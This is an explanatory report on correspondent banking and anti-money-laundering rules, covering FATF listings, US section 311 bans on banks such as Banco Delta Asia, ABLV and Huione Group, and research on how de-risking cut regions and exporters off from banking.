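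Congress strengthened section 319(b) in 2020. A foreign bank could previously keep its correspondent account by starting a court challenge to the subpoena, but now it has to win the challenge. Congress also let investigators subpoena records of any account at the foreign bank that bears on the investigation, not just records about the correspondent account. The section still helps only investigators who already suspect something and know which bank to ask. A New York bank with doubts about a payment cannot use the section and can only ask the foreign bank for information.

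### The questionnaire

Large banks once wrote their own lists of questions, and a small respondent with several correspondents had to answer all of them. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, publishes a standard questionnaire to replace those lists. The 2018 version has more than 100 questions, mostly yes-or-no. They cover ownership and licenses, whether the bank serves shell banks or lets other banks use its accounts, how many people work in its compliance department, which sanctions lists it checks, and how often auditors test its controls. A senior compliance officer and the head of correspondent banking sign the answers.

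The questionnaire makes banks easier to compare, but each bank answers it about itself. FATF treats it as a starting point. White & Case, a law firm, told foreign banks in 2019 that filling in the questionnaire and answering requests was no longer enough, particularly in high-risk countries. It advised them to arrange site visits and regular updates, and to point out their own risky payments before the correspondent bank noticed them.

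A respondent can move large sums through correspondents it has deceived, as Danske Bank, Denmark's largest, did. Its Estonian branch served customers from Russia and other former Soviet countries and moved about $160 billion through US banks. In December 2022 Danske pleaded guilty in New York to bank fraud, admitting that it had misled those banks about the branch's customers and controls. The branch met none of the automatic triggers for enhanced due diligence because it operated on an ordinary Danish license in an EU country. One correspondent recognized from the branch's business that something was wrong and left in 2013, but others stayed for years.

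### Why nobody has to check the customer's customer

The rules are a compromise in which the correspondent bank judges the respondent bank's controls and the respondent judges its own customers. According to the FFIEC, US regulations follow FATF on this point and impose no general duty to check a respondent's customers.

Correspondent banks don't vet each of their respondents' customers mainly because there are too many. A bank with 1,000 respondents that have a million customers each would need a billion files. It would also repeat work that the local bank can do better, since the savings bank in Cusco can read the dealer's papers in its own language and drive past the warehouse. White & Case points out that bank-secrecy and data-protection laws, including the EU's, often stop respondents from handing over customer files.

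FATF's 2016 guidance was also partly an attempt to persuade banks to do less vetting. Banks had come to believe that regulators wanted them to know their customers' customers, and FATF thought this confusion was one reason they were closing accounts. FATF also declined to publish a list of high-risk types of relationship because it feared that banks would apply the list mechanically and drop every customer on it.

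Many banks went further than the rules. A US bank must report suspicious activity regardless of what it knew about the sender, and US authorities enforce sanctions under strict liability, so a bank can break the law without knowing it. The penalty depends partly on how hard the bank tried to comply, which gives banks good reason to collect more information than the regulations require. White & Case says that some correspondents now ask respondents harder questions than the respondents' own regulators do.

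The fines explain much of this. In 2012 HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion, partly because its US arm had given Mexico its lowest risk rating and failed to monitor more than $670 billion in transfers from HSBC's Mexican affiliate. The US arm could have avoided this without knowing each Mexican customer, by recognizing that large amounts of drug money moved through the country and monitoring the affiliate's account accordingly. Compliance officers at other banks concluded more broadly that they would get no credit for keeping an account that later caused trouble.

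### How nested access weakens the compromise

The New York bank's decision about the Lima bank is supposed to cover everyone behind it. That makes some sense for the Lima bank's own customers, whom the Lima bank has checked. But the dealer in Cusco is a customer of the savings bank. In a nested relationship, the respondent lets other banks use its account, so the New York bank relies on the Lima bank to judge how well the savings bank checked the dealer. Only the savings bank has ever checked the dealer, however many banks are in the chain.

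FATF permits nesting if the correspondent knows that the nested banks exist, where they do business, and how the respondent controls them. The correspondent must also have ways to detect nested banks that the respondent has not disclosed. This usually means looking for unfamiliar bank names in payment messages or for far more traffic than the respondent's own business would explain. Checking names fails if the respondent removes them, and checking traffic fails if the nested bank is small.

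American law is looser than FATF's guidance here. It requires a bank to ask about nested accounts only when the respondent falls into one of the categories for enhanced due diligence. For other respondents, the bank decides whether to ask based on its own judgment of risk. The rules are stricter for payable-through accounts, which the respondent's customers use directly, for example by writing checks on the New York account. Under FATF's guidance, the correspondent must be able to identify the person using such an account. It is odd that a customer with a checkbook attracts this scrutiny while a whole bank further down the chain may not, although that bank could be sending payments for thousands of people.

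In 2017, New York's state regulator fined Habib Bank, Pakistan's largest, $225 million, and the bank gave up its New York branch. The regulator had found, among other failings, at least 13,000 payments that might have lacked the details needed to check them against sanctions lists.

### Where the foreign state comes in

The correspondent bank relies on the respondent's government in several ways. That government issues the license, which is most of what distinguishes the respondent from a shell bank. Its supervisor may or may not inspect the respondent. Its laws determine which of the correspondent's questions the respondent may answer.

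According to FFIEC, US banks must normally identify the owners of a company that opens an account, but a foreign bank can be exempt if its home regulator keeps that information. The exemption does not depend on whether the regulator's records are accurate. US banks must still identify anyone who owns at least 10 percent of a foreign bank that needs enhanced due diligence, so the exemption matters most for banks in countries not designated for that scrutiny.

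Under both Recommendation 13 and section 312, correspondent banks are supposed to consider how well a foreign bank is supervised. They work from FATF's country assessments, court databases, newspapers and the supervisor's own publications, and some hire local lawyers or corporate investigators. These sources are fairly good at exposing a supervisor that is short of staff, but worse at exposing one that does its job except at a few banks important to the president. The ban on shell banks does not help with those banks either, since they have offices, managers and valid licenses.

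The scheme known as the Russian Laundromat used court orders to move about $20 billion out of Russia between 2010 and 2014, reporters at the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project found. One front company would claim that another owed it money, with Russian companies as guarantors of the debt. Moldovan judges certified the debts as real and ordered the guarantors to pay. The money went to a Moldovan bank, then to a bank in Latvia, an EU member, and from there around the world. A correspondent bank that asked what the payments were for could have received a genuine court order.

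A correspondent bank can protect itself against this only by looking for patterns. Court orders awarding enormous sums to companies with no employees are suspicious no matter who signed them, and one bank ended its relationship with Danske's Estonian branch because of the kind of business it saw there. But such patterns show up only when a lot of money moves. A sheltering state paying for a few servers or a shipment of chips will not move $20 billion, and its payments will look like the dealer's.

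### What the November 2026 proposal would change

On November 17, 2026, FinCEN proposed changes to its 2016 customer due diligence rule, which requires banks to identify the beneficial owners of companies that open accounts. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) identifies three main changes. First, banks would no longer have to collect the owners' details again each time an existing customer opened another account, which would make permanent an order that took effect in February. Second, FinCEN would confirm that banks may ask about an owner's immigration status and permission to work where other risk factors justify it. Third, banks could no longer accept an individual taxpayer number in place of a Social Security number. The US tax authority issues these taxpayer numbers to people who cannot get a Social Security number.

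The last two changes carry out The White House's *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed in May. WilmerHale, a law firm, welcomes the change that spares banks from collecting the same details twice. It calls the other changes more politically controversial, and warns banks that Congress, the states or a later administration may examine their reasons for asking about immigration. The public can comment until January 19, 2027.

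The proposal covers only the rules on beneficial owners, so it would not change the duties in sections 312, 313 and 319(b), and its effect on correspondent accounts would be slight. A foreign bank whose home regulator keeps no ownership records counts as an ordinary company customer, and its US bank could skip the repeat ownership check when opening a second account. FinCEN argued in February that this relief was unlikely to undermine the system, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the US government. That seems right for a customer whose owners have not changed. The argument is weaker for a bank in a country where shares can pass quietly to a minister's relatives, unless the US bank's ordinary monitoring detects the change.

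Sanneh (2026), in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*, points out that the administration has eliminated most reporting of company owners to the US government. Most American states do not ask for owners' names when a company registers, so a bank in Lima that wants to know who owns a new customer from Delaware will get little help from Delaware's public register.

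## What is done to banks and countries judged complicit?

A New York bank that distrusts a foreign supervisor can ask for more documents or close the account. FATF and the US Treasury can go further by pressuring the foreign government or one of its banks. Neither has much direct power abroad, since FATF cannot fine anyone and the Treasury cannot shut a bank in Phnom Penh. They publish the name of the country or bank, and other banks decide whether doing business there is still worth the risk.

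### From a poor evaluation to the black list

FATF and its regional affiliates send assessors from other governments to examine each country in a "mutual evaluation". The assessors rate how closely the country's laws match the 40 Recommendations and how well its system works in practice under 11 headings, such as supervision and confiscation. In the round of evaluations now ending, a country came under review if, for example, its laws fell short on 20 or more Recommendations or it got the lowest rating on six of the 11 headings. According to FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*, a member government can also nominate a country because of a specific threat. A country with poor ratings gets a year to fix the problems. If it moves too slowly, FATF draws up an action plan with the government and asks for a high-level political commitment.

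This process tended to fill the lists with poor countries that matter little to world finance. FATF (2024) therefore gave priority to its own members, high-income countries, and countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets. It will now leave out countries the UN classifies as least developed, unless its members agree that one poses a significant risk. FATF thinks the change could halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists.

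A country on the grey list has committed to carry out its plan by agreed dates while FATF monitors its progress, according to FATF's *grey list* (2026). FATF does not ask banks to apply enhanced due diligence to customers from these countries, but many banks do. The European Union usually adds these countries to its own high-risk list, which requires European banks to carry out those checks. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 countries and territories in June. On October 30 FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). That leaves Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam and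 Yemen.

Only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar are on FATF's black list. Under Recommendation 19, governments must make their banks apply enhanced due diligence to customers from any country when FATF calls for it. Governments must also be able to restrict business with a country, whether or not FATF asks them to. These restrictions are called countermeasures. FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2026) asks only for enhanced due diligence on Myanmar. It asks governments to close North Korean banks' branches, end correspondent relationships with those banks and limit dealings with North Koreans. For Iran, the countermeasures include refusing new branches and new correspondent accounts, and reviewing existing accounts.

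### American measures against single banks

Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act lets the Treasury act without waiting for FATF's members to agree. FinCEN, a Treasury agency, must first find "reasonable grounds" for concluding that a foreign bank, a country, a type of account or a class of transactions is of "primary money laundering concern". It can then choose among five special measures. Four require US banks to keep extra records and report on transactions or the people behind accounts. The fifth, and strongest, measure bans correspondent accounts or sets conditions on them.

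FinCEN must consult the Secretary of State and the Attorney General before it imposes a special measure. FinCEN's *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group* (2025) lists the other factors it must weigh, including how much legitimate business the bank does and whether the measure would put US banks at a disadvantage. FinCEN does not need a conviction or a judge's approval, and it may rely on classified evidence that the bank never sees. A bank can sue afterwards. In 2015 a federal judge blocked a ban on FBME, a Tanzanian bank that did most of its business in Cyprus, partly because FinCEN had not shown the bank enough of its unclassified evidence. FinCEN redid the rule and won in 2017, but Cyprus had closed the bank's branch there by then. The US Commerce Department has since proposed its own special measures for cloud services.

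A ban also reaches nested access, in which the banned institution's payments pass through other banks' accounts. US banks must take reasonable steps to detect these payments and must warn any foreign bank that seems to serve the banned institution. Very few institutions have to do this work, as FinCEN's *Definition of Huione Group* (2026) estimates that about 78 US banks hold accounts for foreign banks.

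Secondary sanctions punish foreigners for dealing with a target even when no American is involved. In December 2023 President Biden authorized the Treasury to sanction any foreign bank that handled a significant transaction for Russia's military industry. The Treasury could bar the bank from holding correspondent accounts in the United States or freeze its assets there. In June 2024 the Treasury widened its definition of that industry to cover nearly everyone it had sanctioned over the war, including Russia's largest banks.

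| Measure | Who decides | Formal consequence | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey list | FATF members, by consensus | Monitoring of the country's reforms | 18 countries and territories |
| Black list | FATF members, by consensus | Enhanced due diligence | Myanmar |
| Black list with countermeasures | FATF members, by consensus | Restrictions on banks and business | Iran, North Korea |
| Section 311 | US Treasury | Reporting duties, up to a ban on correspondent accounts | Mostly single banks, such as Huione Group |
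| Secondary sanctions | US president and Treasury | Loss of correspondent accounts, or frozen assets | Foreign banks that serve a sanctioned customer |

### Banco Delta Asia, 2005

Banco Delta Asia was a small family-owned bank in Macau, a Chinese territory with its own laws and currency. On September 15, 2005, the Treasury named it under section 311 and proposed to ban its correspondent accounts. The Treasury alleged that the bank had served North Korean state bodies and front companies for more than 20 years and had helped them put counterfeit dollars into circulation.

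Customers withdrew about a third of the bank's deposits within days. Macau's government took over its management and froze about $25 million in some 50 accounts linked to North Korea. The Treasury later said about two dozen banks elsewhere had cut back or ended their North Korean business, though nobody had ordered them to.

Macau's government did roughly what Washington wanted, passing a new money-laundering law and setting up a financial intelligence unit in 2006. Four days after the Treasury's announcement, North Korea had signed a joint statement with the United States and four other countries in which it promised to abandon nuclear weapons. But it then refused to resume the talks unless it got its money back, and in October 2006 it tested a nuclear device. It returned to the talks that December, and in February 2007 it agreed to shut its reactor and the United States promised to resolve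 the issue of the accounts.

The Treasury made the ban final in March 2007 and at almost the same time agreed that Macau could release the money. But no commercial bank, including Bank of China, would transfer it. In June the Federal Reserve Bank of New York passed the money to Russia's central bank, which sent it on to a Russian bank where North Korea had an account. North Korea shut down the reactor the next month.

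Critics said the Treasury had wrecked a nuclear agreement over $25 million, and they doubted the counterfeiting charge. Auditors hired by Macau's government criticized the bank's controls but found no evidence that it had helped circulate counterfeit notes. The bank sued in 2013, and FinCEN withdrew its finding and the ban in 2020. Foreign businesspeople in Pyongyang also complained, because about $7 million of the frozen money belonged to Daedong Credit Bank, a foreign-managed bank that described its business as legitimate. In 2013 the Treasury sanctioned Daedong for helping finance North Korea's weapons trade.

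### ABLV Bank, 2018

ABLV was one of the three largest banks in Latvia, and most of its business came from customers in Russia and other former Soviet countries. On February 13, 2018, FinCEN proposed to ban its correspondent accounts. FinCEN alleged that money laundering was central to ABLV's business, that some of its customers had links to North Korea's missile trade, and that its managers had bribed Latvian officials to avoid trouble.

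FinCEN invited comments for 60 days, but ABLV failed in less than two weeks. Depositors withdrew about €600 million. The European Central Bank (ECB) halted the bank's payments on February 19 and declared four days later that it was failing. Shareholders voted on February 26 to wind it up.

Latvia's government did not defend the bank. That spring parliament forbade banks to serve shell companies that had no real business and published no accounts. Foreigners' share of deposits in Latvian banks fell from about 40 percent to about 20 percent within a year. European assessors still found serious weaknesses that summer, which put Latvia at risk of the grey list. By early 2020 it had raised its ratings to an acceptable level on all 40 Recommendations, and FATF did not list it. Latvia uses the euro, shares a border with Russia and depends on NATO for its defense, so it was in a poor position to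 oppose Washington and the ECB over one bank.

ABLV denied the allegations and complained that it had no chance to answer them. The objection is serious, because withdrawals by depositors brought down the bank long before its reply was due. But Latvia's own regulator had done little in response to years of warnings, and in 2016 it fined ABLV only about €3 million for weak controls against money laundering.

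### Huione Group, 2025

Huione Group is a financial conglomerate in Phnom Penh. One part, Huione Pay, exchanged cryptocurrency for cash. Another, Haowang Guarantee, ran a marketplace on the messaging service Telegram where outside merchants offered money laundering and supplies for scam compounds, including electric batons and electronic shackles. Responding to reports about these goods, the company said detention equipment is "not necessarily" human trafficking. The cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis calculated that the marketplace had processed at least $49 billion since 2021. Reuters reported in 2024 that Hun To, a cousin of Cambodia's prime minister, was a director of Huione Pay, though a directorship does not prove that he knew of any particular payment.

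FinCEN alleged in May 2025 that Huione Group had received at least $4 billion in illicit money between August 2021 and January 2025. It traced at least $37 million to North Korean thefts, $36 million to cryptocurrency investment scams and about $300 million to other online fraud, which together are less than a tenth of the total. It also alleged that a North Korean with deep ties to military intelligence had worked with Huione Pay officials to exchange cryptocurrency for cash, and that senior managers knew of the connection. The group had conceded in July 2024 that its customer checks were "seriously insufficient". Two months later it launched a digital currency that it advertised as impossible to freeze.

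Huione Pay's lawyers argued that it was an independent company and had hired an American consulting firm to fix its compliance. They asked for more time so the firm could report. FinCEN had already given them two extra weeks. It refused a second extension because the lawyers had produced no evidence that the company was independent and the laundering was continuing. The ban on correspondent accounts took effect on November 17, 2025.

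Huione had no known direct presence in the United States, and much of its business was in cryptocurrency, which moves without correspondent banks. Between May 1 and June 17, 2025, after FinCEN had proposed the ban, wallets linked to the group handled more than $10 billion in Tether, a digital currency tied to the dollar. Telegram reportedly banned the group's marketplace, Haowang, in May. Haowang announced it was closing and sent its customers to Tudou Guarantee, another illicit marketplace, in which it had earlier bought a stake.

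Cambodia's response was ambiguous. Its central bank revoked Huione Pay's license in March 2025, before FinCEN published its findings. In June it licensed a payment company, H-Pay. By November H-Pay's signs had replaced Huione Pay's at the headquarters and several branches, and a Huione hotline was directing customers to H-Pay's app. The managers of one scam compound required payments inside it to be made through H-Pay. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money in December, and a notice on H-Pay's door offered them a "Huione Deferred Payment Plan". The central bank reportedly revoked H-Pay's license in April 2026.

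A short-staffed regulator might have missed the connection when it approved H-Pay, which had registered as a company in 2024. That excuse is much weaker after November, when the change of signs was visible from the street. In June 2026 FinCEN proposed to extend its ban to H-Pay and to any "successor entity" that takes over Huione's assets or carries on its business under a new name. FinCEN would then not need to write a new rule each time the owners change the name, but US banks would still have to recognize the new company.

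FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, also accepts what applicants write when they register as money services businesses. Three Huione companies had registered, and two of them appear to have used the address of the same mail-forwarding service in Denver.

### Does listing a country change its laws?

FATF considers its lists effective. *"Black and grey" lists*, a page on which Madagascar's financial intelligence unit (SAMIFIN) reproduces FATF's account, reports that by October 2024 FATF had publicly identified 112 countries and territories, and 85 of them had made the necessary reforms and left the process. But FATF itself decides whether the reforms are sufficient, and some governments would have changed their laws anyway.

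In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse compared how quickly governments that FATF had listed and those it had not passed laws against financing terrorism that met its standard. Listed governments did so faster, and the effect was stronger in countries that depended more on foreign banks. She explains this in *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2021) by arguing that banks treat a listing as a warning about risk and charge more or leave, which leads the country's own financial sector to complain to ministers. Turkey partly fits this account. FATF threatened to suspend Turkey's membership unless it passed an adequate law by February 22, 2013, and parliament passed one on February 7.

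FATF does not choose countries at random, so listed and unlisted countries may differ in ways that affect how fast they legislate. Morse's statistical controls account only for the differences she could measure. Her main outcome is also the passage of a law, which a government can then leave unenforced or enforce against the wrong people. In December 2020 Turkey passed another law that it presented as an answer to FATF's criticism. It let the interior ministry suspend charity officials who faced terrorism charges, and human rights groups said the government would use it against critics. FATF put Turkey on the grey list the following October and demanded, among other things, that it stop disrupting legitimate charities.

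### Does listing cost a country money?

Morse's explanation works only if a listing is expensive. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold tried to measure the cost in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an IMF working paper that covers 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. Many other things drive investors away, too many to control for with so few countries, so Kida and Paetzold used a machine-learning method to select the economic variables that best predict capital inflows and listing. They then estimated the effect of listing with those variables held constant.

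"The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows", a 2021 IMF working paper, found that capital inflows fell by 7.6 percent of GDP on average after a country was put on the grey list. Separate estimates put the fall at 3.0 percent of GDP for foreign direct investment, 2.9 percent for purchases of shares and bonds, and 3.6 percent for other flows, mainly bank loans and deposits.

These are very large numbers, since total inflows in many developing countries are not much more than 7.6 percent of GDP in an ordinary year. The method can control only for measured factors, so it may attribute to the list a loss of confidence that had already begun, for example because of a corruption scandal. The estimate is also an average, and some listed countries have done well. FATF listed Vietnam in June 2023, and foreign companies invested a record $25 billion there in 2024. This may be why Vietnam has been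 slow to reform. FATF put it on notice for the delay in October 2026, according to The Star's *Vietnam remains on FATF 'grey list' of increased monitoring for financial crimes* (2026).

Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found a smaller effect in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016), using records from SWIFT, the network through which banks send payment messages. Listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change. Both results could be right, because one counts payments and the other adds up capital. Together with Vietnam's experience, they suggest that listing usually has a cost, but that 7.6 percent of GDP is probably too high an estimate for most countries.

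### Which governments respond?

Governments respond to pressure when they need foreign banks and have no powerful ally to protect them. FATF put Monaco, which depends on rich foreigners and their bankers, on its grey list in June 2024. The Government of Monaco's *Anti-money laundering* (2025) reports that within 16 months FATF had credited the country with going further than the current review cycle required. It left the list a year later. Iraq's Elaf Islamic Bank also complied after the United States cut it off in 2012 over dealings with Iran. The bank froze its Iranian customers' accounts, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions within a year.

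On the same day in 2012 the Treasury cut off China's Bank of Kunlun from American banks. Kunlun belonged to a Chinese state oil company and had little dollar business to lose. Beijing protested, and Kunlun later became the main channel for payments between China and Iran. The sanctions kept Kunlun's business out of American banks, but they also left China with a bank that could serve Iran without fear of further punishment.

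In 2018 FATF put Pakistan, which needed foreign loans, on its grey list, largely because the country had failed to stop militant groups such as Lashkar-e-Taiba from raising money. Pakistan then convicted the group's founder, Hafiz Saeed, and in 2022 it imprisoned another leader, Sajid Mir, whom officials had earlier reported dead. FATF removed Pakistan from the list that October. This is the best evidence that listing can push a sheltering state to act against people it had protected. But FATF never blacklisted Pakistan, even when the country missed most of its deadlines. FATF decides by consensus, so three or four objecting members can stop a proposal, and China, Turkey and Malaysia reportedly supported Pakistan. India says that the militants still operate with official help.

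Russia's case also shows the limits of consensus. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, and the suspension still stood in mid-2025, according to FATF (2025). Ukraine has repeatedly asked FATF to add Russia to its black list, without success.

Iran has made some concessions, but slowly. In January 2026 it told FATF that it had ratified the UN conventions against organized crime and the financing of terrorism, but FATF judged Iran's reservations to them too broad. FATF also wants Iran to change its law on financing terrorism, which still exempts groups "attempting to end foreign occupation, colonialism and racism". North Korea has ignored the list, and FATF concedes that the country's links to the world financial system have grown despite 15 years of calls for countermeasures.

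FATF has let its own deadlines for Myanmar pass without calling for countermeasures. According to the Hong Kong Security Bureau (2026), FATF had warned that it would consider countermeasures if Myanmar made no further progress by June 2026. In June it gave Myanmar until October, and in October it again asked only for enhanced due diligence. The June delay was consistent with the warning, because FATF had reported some progress, including more seizures of criminal money. FATF also worries about cutting off aid and remittances to people who have no influence over the military government.

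Threats against banks in third countries worked faster. Turkish exports to Russia fell by about a third in the first three months of 2024, after banks that feared the new American sanctions began to refuse payments. China's exports to Russia fell by almost 16 percent in March from a year earlier. Nathaniel Sher of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found that China's monthly exports to Russia of the goods most useful to weapons makers fell from about $600 million in December 2023 to about $300 million in the spring. But traders turned to small regional banks and middlemen, and China's total exports to Russia in 2024 were about 4 percent higher than in 2023. China also retaliated when the EU sanctioned two small Chinese banks in July 2025, barring two Lithuanian banks from doing business with Chinese institutions.

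### Why Cambodia left the grey list

FATF put Cambodia on the grey list in February 2019. The action plan required a legal basis for helping foreign investigators, closer supervision of banks, casinos and property companies, more financial intelligence for the police, and more investigations, prosecutions and confiscations. Cambodia completed the plan, and FATF removed it from the list in February 2023. By then the scam compounds were a large industry, and that August the UN estimated that 100,000 people were being forced to work in them.

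Part of the reason is that FATF checked Cambodia against an old plan, which grew out of an evaluation that FATF's regional affiliate adopted in 2017. Most of the compounds appeared later, especially after the pandemic emptied the casinos. The plan did not mention this industry, so Cambodia did not have to deal with it.

Another reason is that the plan rewarded activity, and a government can raise the number of inspections, reports and prosecutions without acting against anyone important. An inspector checking a casino's records of its gamblers can find the records in order while guards hold people captive on the floors above. Cambodia's central bank had banned payment companies from dealing in cryptocurrency since 2018. The ban looked strict, but Huione Pay held a license throughout the grey-listing.

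FATF's defenders can fairly point out that it assesses a country's controls, not how much crime there is. It also has to keep its promises, because governments would have less reason to start a plan if it added new demands whenever a country finished one. But its assessors work from laws, statistics and interviews and get most of their information from the host government, so they can miss the same exceptions for well-connected firms that correspondent banks miss.

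For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and emailed thousands of company-formation firms in more than 180 countries to ask for an untraceable company. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens such as the Cayman Islands asked for it more often than firms in the United States and other rich countries. An official evaluation could test firms directly in the same way, though a sheltering state would probably object to undercover assessors.

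The evaluations FATF has begun to publish give more weight to results, according to FATF (2025), and its June 2026 statement on Myanmar directly criticized online scams. But Cambodia is due to remain one of the UN's least developed countries until 2029, so under the 2024 criteria FATF will prioritize it for review only if the members agree that it poses a significant risk. A few objections could prevent that.

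## Did bank due diligence cut whole regions off?

When banks withdraw from a country, most of the people who lose service have done nothing wrong. The usual explanation of de-risking begins with HSBC's $1.9 billion penalty in December 2012. In June 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay $8.9 billion, about eight times what it had set aside, for breaking American sanctions on Sudan, Cuba and Iran. In *Broken Relationships*, Borchert, De Haas and colleagues (2023) treat the BNP Paribas fine as the point when banks reassessed the cost of serving foreign banks. Also in June 2014, The Economist reported that large banks were leaving countries and lines of business that might lead to prosecution. By this explanation, they closed the accounts of banks in the Caribbean, the Pacific islands and parts of Africa, and of the firms that migrants use to send money home.

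The World Bank (2015) warned that some banks appeared to be dropping entire classes of customers based on country or type of service. It surveyed 110 banking authorities, 170 local and regional banks and about 20 large international banks. Roughly half of the authorities reported a decline in correspondent relationships, as did 75 percent of the large international banks, which were the ones ending them.

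### Counting the lost relationships

SWIFT's records of payment messages give a better measure than surveys. For each pair of countries, analysts count the banks in one that exchanged messages with banks in the other. If Peruvian banks exchanged messages with three banks in the United States and two in Spain, Peru has five "active correspondents".

The number of active correspondents fell 15.5 percent between 2011 and 2017, and 23 percent for dollar payments, according to Financial Stability Board figures reported in ABA Banking Journal's *Basel* (2018). The Board coordinates financial regulators for the G20. Rice, von Peter and Boar (2020), in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*, found a 20 percent fall by 2018. The longest public series comes from the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), a group of central banks that meets at the Bank for International Settlements.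 These are some of the regional figures in CPMI (2023).

| Region | Change in all correspondents, 2011–22 | Change in dollar correspondents, 2011–22 | Number left in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanesia | −62.6% | −76.0% | 564 |
| Polynesia | −54.0% | −65.5% | 292 |
| Caribbean | −52.1% | −50.7% | 1,596 |
| South America | −50.5% | −53.8% | 2,330 |
| Eastern Africa | −38.1% | −44.2% | 2,763 |
| Western Europe | −31.4% | −37.6% | 22,116 |
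| Western Africa | −22.5% | −29.6% | 2,216 |
| Middle Africa | −20.9% | −33.7% | 711 |
| Northern America | −19.4% | −19.1% | 8,709 |

The Pacific and the Caribbean fit the usual account. Africa fits it less well, because western and central Africa lost a smaller share of their correspondents than western Europe did. Yet in a survey by the World Bank's private-sector arm, IFC (2017), 35 percent of banks in Sub-Saharan Africa reported losing correspondents, against 27 percent worldwide. Each loss matters more in a region with few correspondents.

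CPMI and SWIFT ended the yearly series with the 2022 data. *Cross-border payments* (Smets, 2025), a speech by a senior official at the Bank for International Settlements, still relied on it.

A country that lost half of its correspondent banks was not usually cut off. Rice and colleagues used records of deposits between banks to map the routes a payment could take among 214 countries and territories. In 14 percent of the country pairs, the sending country's banks held deposits in the receiving country, and in another 74 percent a payment could go through one other country. Eight destinations could not receive money through this network, and four Pacific islands could not send it either. The map does not show whether a bank along a route would agree to handle the payment.

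*The Decline in Access To Correspondent Banking Services in Emerging Markets*, a 2018 World Bank study of eight countries, found that large banks had mostly dropped individual banks and seldom whole countries. Many of the dropped banks found a new correspondent, often on worse terms. The exceptions were small island states, where the effect was severe.

### The arithmetic of leaving a market

Let R be what a bank earns in a year from a foreign market, F the fixed cost of checking the banks there, p the chance of a penalty that year and L the size of the penalty. The bank leaves when

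R < F + p × L

Suppose a market brings in $2 million a year, the checks cost $1.5 million, and there is a 1 percent chance of a $100 million fine. The expected fine is $1 million, so the market costs $2.5 million to serve and the bank would expect to lose $500,000 a year by staying. If the same market brought in $20 million, the bank would expect to make $17.5 million and would stay.

The break-even risk differs much more than the revenue does. The small market is worth keeping only if the yearly chance of the fine is below 0.5 percent, but the threshold for the large one is 18.5 percent. A profit-seeking bank would therefore drop a small market with a fairly low risk of money laundering and keep a large one where the risk was many times higher. If the small market brought in only $1 million, the bank would leave even if nobody there laundered money, because the checks alone cost more than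 that.

Collin and colleagues use a similar model in which the bank also chooses how much checking to do. More checking costs more but makes a penalty less likely. A regulator's warning raises the risk of a penalty at every level of checking, so the bank has to spend more to be equally safe, and some customers stop being profitable. They cite one British bank's estimate that enhanced due diligence added £7,000 to £20,000 to the cost of a relationship that otherwise cost no more than £2,400. A respondent bank that brings in £8,000 a year is profitable at a cost of £2,400, but not once enhanced due diligence adds even £7,000.

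Correspondent banks could raise their fees instead, and many did. Borchert and colleagues surveyed respondent banks in eastern Europe, the former Soviet Union, the Middle East and North Africa. Those that still had correspondents reported paying 35 percent more on average in 2019 than in 2017. A bank on a small island has few customers to spread such an increase across.

Another solution is to pool small markets. The correspondent would lose $500,000 on each of five markets like the first one. If one regional bank collected the payments from all five and the correspondent checked only that bank, the correspondent would earn $10 million in revenue, spend $1.5 million on checks and expect $5 million in penalties, for a profit of $3.5 million. The savings on checks thus push small countries toward nested access.

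The data only partly support the model's apparent prediction that the smallest countries would lose the most. In CPMI's breakdown by size, every group of countries with a GDP below $1 trillion lost 20 to 22 percent, while those above it lost 12 percent. Rice and colleagues also found that size mattered little. Losses were heavier in countries with a reputation for corruption, and repeated FATF listing as high-risk was associated with a further loss of about 20 percentage points. Economic and trade growth reduced the losses.

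This is still consistent with the model, since R is the revenue from an account and a bank in a tiny offshore center can handle a lot of business. Growth and trade raise R, and corruption raises p. Correspondents often estimate p from the reputation of the whole country, which hurts honest banks in countries seen as corrupt.

### Exporters whose banks lost a correspondent

The strongest evidence of harm comes from Borchert and colleagues, who studied exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey from 2011 to 2020. They used surveys to find out when each of 23 banks had lost correspondent banks. They then compared similar exporters in the same industry and country, some in towns where at least one bank with a local branch had lost a correspondent and others in towns where none had yet.

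Exporters in the affected towns were 3.8 percentage points less likely to export in the year of the loss and 35.2 points less likely four years later. Two years after the loss, their export revenue was 53 percent lower than the comparison firms'. They replaced part of the lost revenue with sales at home, but after four years they employed 11.8 percent fewer people.

IPP Media's *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (2024), an article by two of the researchers, gives figures from a later version that linked each firm to its main bank. In that version, exporters were 19.8 percentage points less likely to export after four years, a little over half the earlier estimate. Export revenue was 57 percent lower. Small and young firms suffered most because they had the most trouble switching banks.

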